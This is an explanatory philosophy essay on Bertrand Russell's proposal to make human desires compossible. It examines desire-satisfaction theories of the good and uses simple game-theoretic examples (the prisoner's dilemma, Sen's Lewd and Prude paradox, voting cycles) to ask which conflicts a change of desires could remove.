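# Making human desires jointly satisfiable: whether science could do it, and the ethics of engineering preferences

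## What does it mean for desires to be jointly satisfiable?

Two desires are jointly satisfiable, or *compossible*, when a single course of events could satisfy both. A farmer and his neighbour who both want rain on Saturday have compossible desires. If the neighbour instead wants a dry Saturday for an outdoor wedding, their desires conflict. The distinction matters in ethics because many philosophers and economists hold that things are good to the extent that they satisfy people's desires. If they are right, it seems to matter whether people's desires can be satisfied together. And since upbringing and institutions change what people want, it seems possible to make their desires more compossible.

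In *Human Society in Ethics and Politics*, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell (1954) argued that a wise social system would use education and institutions to encourage compossible purposes, meaning those that can be achieved together, and discourage conflicting ones. His proposal raises the questions of whether anyone can change desires in this way and whether doing so is ethically permissible. Teachers, advertisers and legislators have long faced both questions, and designers of machines that learn people's preferences face them too.

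### Desires, preferences and the good

A desire is a state of wanting something to be so. Philosophers disagree about what wanting is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Rival theories define desire in terms of pleasure, apparent goodness, attention or a kind of learning instead of action. The dispute hardly matters here, because whether two desires can be jointly satisfied depends on their content, which most of these theories take to be a state of affairs.

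People say that Nora wants tea, which names an object but doesn't specify what would satisfy her. Presumably she wants to drink a cup soon, not to own a cup that she never drinks or to drink one some day. Even "drink a cup soon" may be too loose, since Nora could fairly protest if the tea were stale or poisoned. These details matter because desires that look opposed when stated briefly may be compatible when stated in full. Suppose one sister wants the family house so that she can live in it, and the other wants it only to stay out of strangers' hands. Both "want the house", and selling it to the first sister satisfies both.

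A state of affairs satisfies a desire when it includes what the person wants, even if the person never feels satisfied or finds out. Russell mentions Charles II, who hoped as he was dying that his mistress Nell Gwyn would not starve. Whether that desire was satisfied depended on what happened to her after his death, which he could not know.

People want some things for their own sake, such as pleasure or their children's welfare, and other things only as a means. A woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she has booked a skiing trip gains nothing from the snow if she cancels the trip. The distinction also matters when desires conflict. Two cooks who both want the only oven at six may each want it only to have a hot dinner by eight. If so, a second way to cook would resolve the conflict. A substitute won't help if both people want the disputed thing for its own sake.

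A preference, by contrast, ranks one option above another by what a person wants, so it always involves two options, while a desire can have a single object. Someone can want both tea and coffee and prefer the coffee. Preferences are closely related to the strength of desires. On the common view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the stronger of two desires is the one a person is disposed to act on when, other things being equal, she believes that she can satisfy either but not both.

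The *preference-based account of the good* holds that things are good because, and to the degree that, they satisfy desires or preferences. Russell defined good as "satisfaction of desire". He called one occurrence better than another if it satisfies more desires or a more intense one, and he gave equally intense desires equal weight no matter whose they are. His definition concerns the good of everyone taken together, while much of the later literature asks what is good for one person. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2016) describes the view that people do well by getting what they want as one of the leading answers to that second question, with especially deep roots in economics.

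Its main attraction is that it ties what is good for a person to what that person cares about. The philosopher Peter Railton held that whatever is valuable in itself for someone must have some connection with what she would find compelling or attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. It is hard to believe that we benefit someone by giving her things that don't appeal to her and never will.

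The standard doubt about satisfying people's desires is that people want things that harm them. Heathwood's example is a man who badly wants a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Many philosophers respond by counting only the desires a person would have if he knew and vividly appreciated the facts. But this includes desires that the person doesn't actually have. The philosopher James Griffin objected that it would be no favour to give him caviar now merely because a better-educated Griffin would want it.

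Heathwood's own reply keeps the theory unchanged. He argues that getting the pie is good in itself for the man but bad for him on the whole, because the allergic reaction frustrates many of his other desires, such as to avoid feeling sick and to go on a hike. If that is right, the harm comes from a conflict between desires within one person's life, since satisfying the desire for pie stops the man from satisfying too many of his others.

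### Compossible and conflicting desires

Russell calls two desires compossible when both can be satisfied, and conflicting when satisfying one is incompatible with satisfying the other. If two men are candidates for the Presidency of the United States, their desires conflict, because one of them must be disappointed. If two men want to become rich, one by growing cotton and the other by manufacturing cotton cloth, their desires are compossible, because both can succeed. One person's desires can also conflict, as when a man wants to get drunk tonight and to have his faculties at their very best tomorrow morning.

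He took the word from the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who applied it to things rather than desires. Messina and Rutherford explain in *Leibniz on Compossibility* that Leibniz wanted to show, against Spinoza, that not everything possible is actual. Leibniz argued that some possible things cannot belong to the same world. For example, two men in the same world can both be over two metres tall, but they cannot each be the tallest man alive, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Modal Metaphysics*.

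In a later chapter, Russell extended the definition from pairs to any number of desires, which are compossible when "the same state of affairs" can satisfy all of them. He remarked that what applies to two desires applies equally to groups. This is true of the definition, but checking a group pair by pair can give the wrong answer. If three friends each want a lift to the coast in a car with two free seats, any two of them can go but not all three, so their desires conflict as a group even though every pair is compossible.

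The definition is easy to state formally. Let *A* be the set of attainable states. A "state" has to be a whole course of events here and not a snapshot, since the drinker's two desires concern different days. For each desire *d*, let *S(d)* be the set of all states that would satisfy it, whether or not anyone can bring them about. Then the desires *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ are compossible when

*A* ∩ *S*(*d*₁) ∩ … ∩ *S*(*d*ₙ) ≠ ∅

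In words, at least one attainable state lies in all the sets. The desires conflict when no attainable state does.

In the example of the three friends, the attainable states that matter are the three ways of filling both seats: Ann and Ben go, Ann and Carl go, or Ben and Carl go. The first two satisfy Ann's desire, the first and third satisfy Ben's, and the second and third satisfy Carl's. Each pair of desires is satisfied together in one of these states, but no state satisfies all three.

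This statement doesn't account for how strong the desires are or what share of them can be satisfied. If a thousand people want something and only 999 can have it, their desires are not compossible, even though nearly everyone can get what they want. Desires are also compossible if they could all be satisfied, whether or not they ever are. The cotton grower's and the cloth maker's desires were compossible even if both go bankrupt.

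Russell notes that a man may wish that Hannibal had won the Second Punic War. No attainable state satisfies that wish, so no group of desires that includes it is jointly satisfiable, but it would be odd to say that the wish conflicts with the man's desire for lunch. It is clearer to say that desires conflict only if each could be satisfied in the absence of the others.

People can have compossible desires without having the same tastes. The grower and the manufacturer need not share a taste for anything except money, while two people who want the same office share a taste but conflict. The word "same" can obscure this difference. When each candidate wants *himself* to be President, no outcome satisfies both, whereas two voters who want Smith to win are satisfied by the same outcomes. Compossibility also depends on whose desires are included. Russell observed that in wartime all the citizens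 of a country have compossible desires for victory, but those desires are incompatible with the enemy's opposite desires.

Unselfish desires can conflict too. Russell imagined one group that wishes all the world to be communist and another that wishes all the world to be Catholic, and nobody in either group need want anything for himself. He was more optimistic about personal goodwill, and wrote that people who feel benevolently towards each other have compossible desires. They usually do, but if two devoted friends are beside a lifeboat with one place left and each wants the other to take it, their desires conflict just as much as if each wanted the place for himself.

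Joint satisfiability also differs from consistency in one person's preferences. Philosophers and economists often require a rational person's preferences to be *transitive*, meaning that if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) illustrates a failure with a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A. If she will pay ten cents for each swap she prefers, a dealer can trade her the same three stamps indefinitely and collect ten cents every time. Her desires to own the stamps may still be jointly satisfiable. If the dealer gave her all three, she would have every stamp she wanted, and her preferences among them would still be circular.

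The drinker has the opposite problem. He may rank his options consistently, with a drunken night and a clear morning first, a sober night and a clear morning second, and a drunken night and a hungover morning third. That ranking is enough to determine that he should stay sober, but he still doesn't get both things he wanted, because his first choice is unattainable.

### Two remedies for conflict

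The formal statement involves the attainable states and the sets of states that satisfy each desire, so there are two ways to remove a conflict. One is to enlarge *A*, the set of attainable states. The three friends can hire a bigger car. A pill that prevented hangovers would make the drinker's first choice attainable without changing what he wants. The other way is to change the desires. Carl may come to want a weekend at home, or the drinker may find that he wants an evening of company and two glasses of wine.

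Making more states attainable does not help when no state, attainable or not, would satisfy both desires. Two rivals who each want to be richer than the other, another of Russell's examples, will conflict however much wealth there is. The two candidates are in the same position as long as only one person can be President. Creating a second high office would help only if one of them came to want it.

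If a person drops a desire, one set disappears from the condition. If he becomes less particular, so that more states would satisfy him, one of the sets grows. Neither change can make compossible desires conflict, but replacing one desire with another can. For example, if a cotton grower stops wanting to be rich and starts wanting to be the richest man in the county, his new desire conflicts with that of any neighbour who also wants to be the richest.

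Desires can also be changed more or less deeply. Russell listed several influences that bring a person's conduct into line with the general good, all of which he thought work through desire. He wrote that he would steal if there were no criminal law, but fear of prison keeps him honest. A wise upbringing may instead give someone a generous nature, so that he spontaneously wants the good of others. Fear of prison acts on desires for means. The man it deters no longer wants to steal the silver, but he would still like to have it, and he goes without. Upbringing can change what he wants for its own sake, so he need not go without anything he wants. It is therefore more promising for Russell's purposes, since he valued compossible desires as a means to a greater total of satisfaction.

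## Are jointly satisfiable desires better than conflicting ones?

Russell thought that jointly satisfiable desires are usually better than conflicting ones, and he held some version of this view for sixty years. Harry Ruja, in *Russell on the Meaning of "Good"*, traces it to a paper Russell read to a Cambridge discussion society in 1894. Russell argued there that we can judge desires by whether everyone could satisfy them, and by that standard mutual love is better than mutual hatred. By 1927 he had turned the idea into a supreme moral rule: act so as to produce harmonious rather than discordant desires. He argued for it most fully in 1954.

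### Russell's argument

In *Human Society in Ethics and Politics*, Russell started from the observation that people who didn't care what happened to them would accept any fate, and would never have thought of calling anything good or bad. He inferred that a definition of "good" must mention desire, as his own does. He claimed that the consequences of his definition agree better with most people's ethical feelings than those of any other defensible definition, but not that it was the only one possible.

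The rest of the argument can be laid out in steps:

1. Good is the satisfaction of desire, and more satisfaction is better than less.
2. Equally strong desires count equally, no matter who has them.
3. There can be more satisfaction in total where desires are compossible than where they conflict.
4. So compossible desires are preferable as means to the good.
5. What adults want depends to a very large extent on their education and opportunities.
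6. So a wise social system will use education and institutions to encourage compossible desires and discourage conflicting ones.

Russell gives the first four steps in a chapter called "Good and Bad" and the last two in his introduction. He illustrates the early steps with a small boy who has secretly received twelve chocolates and has eleven companions with none. If the boy eats all twelve, each gives him less satisfaction than the one before, and the last gives him hardly any. If he keeps one and gives one to each companion, every chocolate gives as much satisfaction as the first would have given him. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a boy's first chocolate is worth 12 units of satisfaction and each further one a unit less. Eating all twelve himself then produces 78 units, while sharing them produces 144.

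The comparison depends on counting every boy's satisfaction equally. Someone who counted only the greedy boy's would prefer the 78 units he gets from all twelve chocolates to the 12 he would get from one. Sharing also gives the generous boy what he wants, whereas a greedy boy whose teacher forced him to share would still want the other eleven chocolates, just as the man deterred by prison would still like the silver.

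The definition seems to give the wrong answer about cruelty. If A wants B to suffer and B does suffer, A has what he wants, and this hardly seems to improve the world. As Ruja notes, Russell raised this objection himself in 1910, when he believed that "good" was indefinable. In 1954 he replied that the whole state of affairs isn't good, because it frustrates B's desires and those of ordinary people who bear B no ill will. He then tried to imagine A being satisfied without frustrating these other desires, by supposing that A is a lunatic in an asylum, filled with insane hatred of B. Russell thought it would be better on the whole to let A believe that B was suffering than to drive him into fits of rage at the thought of B's prosperity.

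This example doesn't quite fit the definition. A wants B to suffer, so if B is thriving, A's desire is unsatisfied, even if he believes that B is suffering and feels contented. The false belief gives him relief from rage, which he presumably also wants. In a clearer case, B would have a toothache that he would have had whatever A wanted. The toothache is bad, but Russell is committed to the view that the world is slightly better if A, in an asylum, happens to want B to have it. Many people will think that A's satisfaction has no value, or negative value.

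Russell accepted the consequence. He wrote that such a satisfaction adds its "modest quota" to the total of good, and he saw no reason to call any satisfaction bad in isolation. He therefore ranks desires as right or wrong only as means. Right desires are compossible with as many other desires as possible, so a minority's desires may fail the test merely because most people want something else. Wrong desires are those that people can satisfy only by thwarting others. Malice counts as wrong because it thwarts other people's desires, and if it ever stopped doing so, Russell would not object to it.

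It follows that joint satisfiability has no value of its own either, so the case for encouraging jointly satisfiable desires has to rest on how much satisfaction they produce.

### The step Russell called obvious

Russell called it obvious that there can be more satisfaction where desires are compossible. This is easy to prove if we compare groups of desires that are equal in number and strength. Let the desires have positive strengths *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ, so that satisfying them all yields *w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ. If the desires are compossible, some attainable state yields the whole sum. If they conflict, every attainable state leaves at least one unsatisfied, so the best total falls short of the sum by at least the strength of the weakest desire.

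Whether people's desires conflict can depend on which desires we include, as an example of Ruja's shows. Russell wrote that people who feel malevolent towards each other have incompatible desires. But if two duellists fire at the same moment and both aim well, each gets his wish for the other's death, so their hatreds are compossible. Each man's hatred does conflict with the other's wish to live.

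Suppose all four desires are equally strong. If both men die, they satisfy their hatreds but not their desires to live. If both survive, the reverse is true. If only one survives, he gets both things he wanted and his opponent gets neither. Every outcome satisfies exactly two of the four desires. Now suppose the men come to wish each other well. Each still wants to live, and each now wants the other to live too, so they can satisfy all four desires by putting down their pistols. This kind of case best supports Russell, because the number and strength of the desires haven't changed, but the most that can be satisfied together has risen from two to four.

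The answer is less clear when the desires also differ in strength. Suppose two diners want different desserts, each with strength 1, and the kitchen has both. Two pianists have worked for years towards the same first prize, and each wants it with strength 10. The diners' desires are jointly satisfiable, but satisfying both yields only 2, while satisfying the winning pianist's desire yields 10. If good is simply the satisfaction of desire, the pianists' conflicting desires produce five times as much good as the diners' desires.

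This result seems to leave out the losing pianist. Russell's definition gives her disappointment no weight of its own, since a frustrated desire adds nothing to the total, just as if she had never had it. If we subtract the strength of frustrated desires from the strength of satisfied ones, the diners come out ahead. But subtraction doesn't always favour compossible desires, as we can see by making one pianist a little less keen:

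| Desires | Satisfied | Frustrated | Satisfied minus frustrated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two compossible desires of strength 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Two rival desires of strength 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Rival desires of strengths 10 and 7, the stronger satisfied | 10 | 7 | 3 |

We could also give frustration more or less weight than satisfaction. If each unit of frustration cancels *k* units of satisfaction, the equally keen pianists yield 10 − 10*k*, which is less than the diners' 2 only if *k* exceeds 0.8. For the unequal pianists, *k* must exceed about 1.14. So Russell's conclusion depends on how bad it is to want something and not get it, which his definition doesn't specify.

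It seems right to count frustration as well as satisfaction. A woman who badly wants her migraine to stop, and can't stop it, is worse off than a woman who has no migraine and no such desire. Neither has satisfied a desire for relief, so counting only satisfactions would miss the difference. Russell could have counted frustration too without giving up much. Later in the book he considers a theory on which the right act is the one with the best balance of value over "disvalue", a term he applies to pain.

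But if frustration counts heavily enough, a society could do well by teaching its members to want very little, which Russell would not have welcomed. He wrote in his preface that he wished to see a world where "emotions are strong but not destructive", and in his introduction that human existence would lose its savour without the life of impulse. He wanted desires to be both strong and compatible, but we can't tell from his argument how much strength to give up for compatibility when the two conflict.

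Two American philosophers had earlier defended principles close to Russell's. In *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life* (1891), William James held that whatever anyone demands is good to that extent. Since the world can't satisfy every demand, he thought we should satisfy as many as we can and cause the least dissatisfaction overall. James therefore takes frustration into account, and his principle seems to favour the two diners, who both get what they want. But he was mainly asking which existing demands to meet. He advised anyone whose ideals clashed with other people's to look for a way to realise them that would also satisfy the others. This would enlarge the set of attainable states rather than change desires.

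Ralph Barton Perry came closer to Russell's proposal in *General Theory of Value* (1926). Perry held that anything has value if someone takes an interest in it, and he thought of the highest good as a harmony of everyone's interests. One of his standards for comparing values was inclusiveness, which means that satisfying two interests is better than satisfying only one of them. We can apply this standard without measuring how strong anyone's interests are. It works for the duellists once they have made peace, because sparing both men satisfies everything that any other outcome would, and more. But we can't use it to rank the diners against the pianists, since neither pair's interests include the other's.

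To compare jointly satisfiable desires with conflicting ones, we would have to measure how strongly different people want things. Ruja thinks the most promising measure is the amount of pain a person would accept to get what she wants. He also warns of tyranny if one person may tell another what sacrifices to make for noble ends. The measure itself has a difficulty too, because if two people want the same job equally, the one who minds pain less will accept more of it and seem to want the job more. The invented strengths of 1 and 10 hide this problem, but anyone who tried to apply Russell's definition would face it.

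Even when desires are equal in number and strength, making them compossible may not lead to more satisfaction. Two women who buy tickets in different raffles have compossible desires, but if each has one chance in a hundred, the expected number of winners is only 0.02. Two finalists in a tennis tournament have conflicting desires, but one of them is certain to win. In the chapter on good and bad, Russell writes only that there *can* be more satisfaction where desires are compossible, while in the introduction he writes that a world of compossible aims is *likely* to be happier. His advice about education depends on the second claim, which is about how people and institutions behave and doesn't follow from the meaning of "compossible".

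People's desires also affect bystanders. Two chemists who each want to be the first to make a vaccine can't both succeed, but their rivalry may bring it sooner to thousands of people who want it. If desires matter only as means, these effects have to count. Russell concluded that love is preferable to hate, co-operation to competition and peace to war, but added that he was "only stating what is likely to be true in most cases". His generalization is plausible for hatred and war, which usually frustrate many people besides the enemies themselves, but less plausible for competition, from which bystanders often gain.

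### The dispute over the definition

The argument so far has assumed that satisfying desires is what makes things good. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore gave a reason to doubt definitions of this kind. If "good" simply meant "satisfying desire", it would be pointless to ask whether satisfying A's desire for B's suffering is good, because anyone who understood the words would know the answer, just as they know that bachelors are unmarried. Since the question about A seems real, Moore would conclude that the two expressions differ in meaning. Charles Pigden, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Moral Philosophy*, suggests that Moore probably devised this argument to deal with a definition Bertrand Russell had proposed in the 1890s, that the good is what we desire to desire.

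Russell had a possible answer in 1954, because he recommended his definition for its consequences and not as a report of how people use the word. But this answer leads to a further objection, which Pigden makes to another set of definitions that Russell gives later in the same book. Russell observes that people mostly approve of acts because of the effects they expect. He defines good effects as those that lead to approval, and right acts as those likely to have the best effects. He writes that if readers accept these definitions, ethical statements will be true or false in the same sense as scientific ones.

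Pigden replies that the definitions are false if Russell meant them as accounts of what the words mean. If he meant them as proposals to use the words in a new way, readers can reject them without error, and can reject the rest of Russell's ethics along with them. In Pigden's view, something people can reject without error hardly counts as knowledge. It seems people can also reject "satisfaction of desire" without error, since someone who thinks satisfied cruelty is worthless needn't have misunderstood a word or overlooked a fact.

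The two sets of definitions also lead to different conclusions. When he gives the later one, Russell denies that we value pleasures in proportion to their intensity. He thinks we would not welcome Circe, the enchantress who turned Odysseus's men into pigs, even if we were persuaded that pigs are happier than human beings. On the earlier definition, it is hard to see what would be wrong with her offer if the pigs' desires were as strong as ours and more fully satisfied.

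Russell seems to have come to accept something like Pigden's view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that within a month of the book's publication, he expressed "complete agreement" with the emotivism of the British philosopher A. J. Ayer. Emotivists hold that moral judgements express feelings or wishes and don't state facts. Russell had published a theory of this kind in 1935, when he took "X is good" to mean roughly "Would that everyone desired X!" A wish is neither true nor false, so if this theory is right, nobody can prove that harmonious desires are better than conflicting ones. Russell later wrote in a letter that any ethics that claims to be objective relies on a concealed ethical premise, which its defenders can't prove if someone disputes it. In his own argument, that premise is the definition of good.

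Compossibility also plays a part in Russell's emotivism. In *Bertrand Russell: Moral Philosopher or Unphilosophical Moralist?* (2004), Pigden points out that Russell can explain how moral judgements contradict each other even though they are neither true nor false. "X is good" expresses a wish that everyone should desire X, "X is bad" expresses a wish that nobody should, and no state of affairs could fulfil both. So on this theory, a moral disagreement is a conflict between desires about what people should want.

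This applies to Russell's own proposal. When he recommends harmonious desires, he is expressing a desire about other people's desires, and it conflicts with the desires of anyone who admires struggle for its own sake. Russell may not have minded this description, since according to Ruja, at seventy-one he called the wish to harmonise desires the chief motive of his political and social beliefs. But he was never comfortable with emotivism. In 1960 he wrote that he could neither refute the arguments for it nor believe that the only thing wrong with wanton cruelty was that he didn't like it.

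If we read Russell's definition as a proposal, part of his argument still holds. Anyone who wants people to get more of what they want, and who gives equal weight to equal desires, has a reason to prefer jointly satisfiable desires when the number of desires, their strength and their chances of success stay the same. This reason doesn't depend on a theory of what "good" means, or on satisfaction being the only good. Most people who reject the definition would still agree that, other things being equal, it matters whether people get what they want. But someone who also values knowledge or fairness, whether or not anybody wants them, will need to ask how a change of desires would affect these before agreeing to it.

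Russell suggested in 1927 why people might accept a proposal like his. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he thought "good" was mainly a social concept, which people use to resolve conflicts between desires. A standard that favoured one person's or one nation's desires would be little use for this, because everyone else would have reason to reject it. In *Human Society in Ethics and Politics* he argues similarly that what someone ought to do depends on who is speaking unless we count the interests of all mankind, or of everything that can feel.

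This won't persuade someone who expects to win the conflict. Russell admitted that if one outcome would please A more and another B, and we consider only these two people, there seems to be no argument for one outcome over the other. This is surprising, since his definition apparently favours whichever of them has the stronger desires. Perhaps he meant that the definition gives the loser no reason based on what the loser already cares about. Russell held that people do what is right only if they want to, so he saw the practical problem as how to influence what they want.

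## Which conflicts can a change of desires remove?

Of all desires, Russell most wanted to encourage goodwill towards other people. We can test how much conflict goodwill removes with the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player who cares only about her own payoff does better by defecting whatever the other does, because she gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two such players therefore get 1 each, although they could have had 3 by cooperating.

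### How much goodwill is enough?

Now suppose each player also cares about the other's payoff. She multiplies it by a weight *a* and adds the result to her own payoff. A weight of 0 means she is selfish, a positive weight means she has goodwill toward the other player, and a negative weight means she has ill will. For simplicity, assume both players have the same weight.

| Outcome | Her payoff | The other's payoff | Value to her |
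| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 + 3*a* |
| She cooperates, the other defects | 0 | 5 | 5*a* |
| She defects, the other cooperates | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 + *a* |

If the other player cooperates, cooperating is at least as good for her as defecting when 3 + 3*a* ≥ 5, that is, when *a* ≥ 2/3. If the other player defects, cooperating is at least as good when 5*a* ≥ 1 + *a*, that is, when *a* ≥ 1/4. Cooperation is therefore a best reply to either move when *a* is at least 2/3.

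At weights between 1/4 and 2/3, each player wants to defect if the other cooperates and to cooperate if the other defects. At a weight of 1/2, for example, each player values defecting against a cooperator at 5, mutual cooperation at 4.5, cooperating with a defector at 2.5 and mutual defection at 1.5. Each would therefore like to defect while the other cooperates. Moderate goodwill doesn't end the conflict, but it gives both players a reason to avoid mutual defection, the worst outcome.

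At a weight of 1, both players want the total payoff to be as large as possible, so they rank all four outcomes the same way. At a weight of −1, each wants only to be as far ahead of the other as possible. Their values for any outcome then add up to zero, so one can gain only what the other loses.

Too much goodwill also makes the players' desires conflict. When the weight *a* is greater than 1.5, 5*a* is greater than 3 + 3*a*, so each player's favourite outcome is the one in which she gets nothing and the other gets 5. Both still cooperate, because cooperation is still the best reply to either move, but neither gets her first choice. They share a favourite outcome only when *a* is between 2/3 and 1.5.

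Dividing a cake gives a more extreme result. Suppose two people value cake linearly, so each slice is worth as much to them as the one before. If one of them keeps a share *x*, she values the division at *x* + *a*(1 − *x*), or *a* + (1 − *a*)*x*, where *a* is the weight she gives the other person's share. This value rises with *x* when *a* is below 1, so she wants the whole cake, and falls with *x* when *a* is above 1, so she wants the other person to have it all. She is indifferent to how they divide it only when *a* is exactly 1.

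Raising both weights from 0 to 0.9 therefore leaves their first choices as opposed as before. But each now loses only a tenth as much by going without the cake as a selfish person would, so they may not think it worth a quarrel. If the weights rise to 1.1, they have a new conflict, like the two friends at the lifeboat who each want the other to take the last place.

The change is more gradual if each portion gives less satisfaction than the one before. Suppose two boys divide Russell's twelve chocolates, valued as before at 12 units for a boy's first, 11 for his second and so on. A selfish boy wants all twelve. If he gives his friend's satisfaction a weight of 1/2 relative to his own, he wants eight for himself and four for his friend, so two such boys want sixteen chocolates between them. With a weight of 1, each wants an equal division. With a weight of 2, they disagree again, because each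 wants to keep four and give the other eight.

In each of these examples, the conflict disappears when people care about others as much as about themselves. Russell took the commandment to love one's neighbour as oneself to mean that we should pursue the general good, which corresponds to a weight of 1. Someone who wanted to make desires compatible would have reason to encourage that degree of concern, but not as much self-sacrifice as possible.

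### Scarcity and rank

The cake and the chocolates are examples of scarcity, where people conflict because there isn't enough for everyone. Impartial goodwill can remove such a conflict, and so can a difference in tastes. If one child comes to prefer the icing and the other the sponge, both can have what they want. But often nobody's desires need to change, because a second cake would resolve the conflict just as well.

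Producing more doesn't help people who want to have more than others, like Russell's two rivals for wealth. Economists, following Fred Hirsch, use the term *positional goods* for things whose value to a person depends on how her share compares with other people's. A degree, for example, may help someone get a job mainly because most other applicants don't have one, and that advantage disappears if everyone gets a degree.

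In *Human Society in Ethics and Politics*, Russell argued that once people have what they need to survive, their most important political motives are acquisitiveness, rivalry, vanity and love of power. Rivalry is a desire for rank, and love of power often is too. So economic growth may leave people with a larger proportion of desires that further growth can't satisfy for everyone at once.

Another of Russell's examples suggests that a change of desires can help here. He wrote that Huygens and Leibniz were delighted by a rumour that Newton had gone mad, whereas the poet Alexander Pope could praise Newton sincerely because he had no ambition to be a great scientist. Pope didn't need to give up ambition, since he could try to be the best poet. If people care about different kinds of success, more of them can come first in the kind they care about. This has limits, because a town of a thousand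 people with fifty competitions still has at least 950 who win none of them.

It also matters why someone wants a high rank. If an applicant wants to come first only because there is one job and she needs an income, persuading her not to care about her rank won't remove the conflict. She would have to stop wanting the job or the income. Creating another job seems a better remedy. Changing desires is more promising when people want to outrank others for its own sake.

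### Ill will

Some people want others to be worse off even when they gain nothing themselves. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes economic games designed to study this, including "money burning" games. In these games, a preference is antisocial if the player is willing to harm others at a cost to herself. We can express this with the same weights. If a player pays one pound to destroy five pounds of someone else's money, the value of the outcome to her changes by −1 − 5*a*. This is positive only if *a* is below −0.2, so a selfish player, for whom *a* is 0, would not pay.

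Ill will seems the best candidate for removal. If the player stops wanting to harm the other person, they both keep their money, without needing a larger supply of anything. But people also pay to punish those who break social norms, which Edge distinguishes from spite. If someone removed every desire to make others worse off, cheats might have less to fear. So it would be important to know why a person wants to harm someone before trying to change that desire.

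### Wishes about other people's lives

People can also conflict because each cares about how the other lives. The economist Amartya Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, made this kind of desire the basis of a well-known paradox. There is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and two men, Lewd and Prude, rank three outcomes as follows:

| | Lewd | Prude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First choice | Prude reads it | Nobody reads it |
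| Second choice | Lewd reads it | Prude reads it |
| Third choice | Nobody reads it | Lewd reads it |

As Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) describes their motives, Lewd would enjoy reading the book but would enjoy corrupting Prude even more. Prude would hate reading it, but he thinks reading it himself is less dangerous than letting Lewd read it.

Now suppose a planner wants to rank the three outcomes from the point of view of society. She accepts the *Pareto principle*, according to which one outcome is better than another if everyone prefers it. She also accepts a liberal principle, that each man's own preference should settle whether he reads the book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains how these principles lead to a contradiction:

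1. Lewd would rather read the book than have nobody read it, and this concerns only his own reading. So "Lewd reads it" is better than "nobody reads it".
2. Prude would rather have nobody read the book than read it himself, and this concerns only his own reading. So "nobody reads it" is better than "Prude reads it".
3. Both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it". So by the Pareto principle, "Prude reads it" is better than "Lewd reads it".

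Each outcome is therefore worse than one of the others, so the planner has no best outcome to choose. Sen proved that any method of ranking outcomes that satisfies both principles for every possible set of preferences will sometimes produce a cycle like this. He concluded that the Pareto principle can have illiberal results.

Several critics have replied that Sen's liberal principle misdescribes rights. Perhaps a right to decide what to read is just a freedom to act, and doesn't affect how a planner should rank outcomes. But if the two men are simply left free, Lewd will read the book and Prude won't, even though both would prefer the opposite, much like players who both defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Other philosophers hoped that the paradox might be less serious if we allowed for differences in how people understand the same events. Mapping Ignorance reports that Hun Chung has proved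 a more general version of Sen's theorem, in which the conflict can arise even when we do.

The paradox disappears if the men's preferences change so that each cares only about what he reads himself. Lewd then wants to read the book and Prude wants not to, so Lewd's reading it satisfies them both. The planner no longer faces a contradiction, because Prude no longer prefers reading the book himself to letting Lewd read it.

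If Prude alone becomes tolerant, that removes the planner's contradiction, but Lewd still wants Prude to read the book and will be disappointed. So a change that makes a satisfactory social ranking possible may not make the desires jointly satisfiable.

When people can't give up their wishes about others, they may still share a desire that matters more to them. Russell thought that rival groups of communists and Catholics could avoid a trial of strength only by finding another desire in common, such as avoiding war. This wouldn't make their original desires jointly satisfiable, but it would give both groups a reason to accept an outcome that neither likes best.

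### Conflicts that depend on beliefs

Sometimes people want different things only because they have different beliefs. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi describes Ron, a pneumonia patient who wants medicine B because he doesn't know that it is useless against pneumonia and that medicine A is the best treatment. If his doctor wants to give him A, they disagree about the prescription, but both want Ron to get better. Ron needs information about the medicines rather than a change in his underlying desires.

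Russell thought that many moral disagreements were of this kind. He wrote that when communities disagree about which acts are right, it is generally because they have different beliefs about the acts' effects, and that they disagree much less about which effects are desirable. If he was right, we could remove many conflicts without changing what anyone wants for its own sake. But some would remain. Harsanyi points out that correct information is the same for everyone, so if fully informed people still prefer different things, it must be because their innate drives, experiences and social influences differ.

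False beliefs can also make people agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two men who both prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Suppose each thinks he has an 80 per cent chance, and neither would fight if he thought it was below 60 per cent. They can't both be right, because their chances of winning can't add up to more than 100 per cent. Once they know the true odds, at least one of them will want to call off the duel, so better information would end their agreement and might prevent a death.

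So we can't measure the harmony of people's desires by whether they choose the same option. The two men agree about whether to fight, but each wants to be the one who wins. Ron and his doctor want the same result, though they choose different medicines.

### Making majority decisions possible

A smaller change of desires may be enough if the aim is only to let a group make a decision. Suppose Ann, Bea and Cal must choose a low, medium or high tax. From best to worst, Ann ranks them low, medium, high; Bea ranks them medium, high, low; and Cal ranks them high, low, medium. Ann and Cal prefer low to medium, Ann and Bea prefer medium to high, and Bea and Cal prefer high to low. Whichever tax they choose, a majority would prefer another one. The French thinker Nicolas de Condorcet discovered this kind of *voting cycle* in the eighteenth century.

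The cycle disappears if everyone's preferences are *single-peaked*, which means that we can arrange the options in a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it on either side. Ann and Bea already satisfy this condition when we arrange the taxes from low to high. Cal doesn't, because he likes both extremes better than the middle. If he comes to prefer medium to low, medium beats both low and high by two votes to one.

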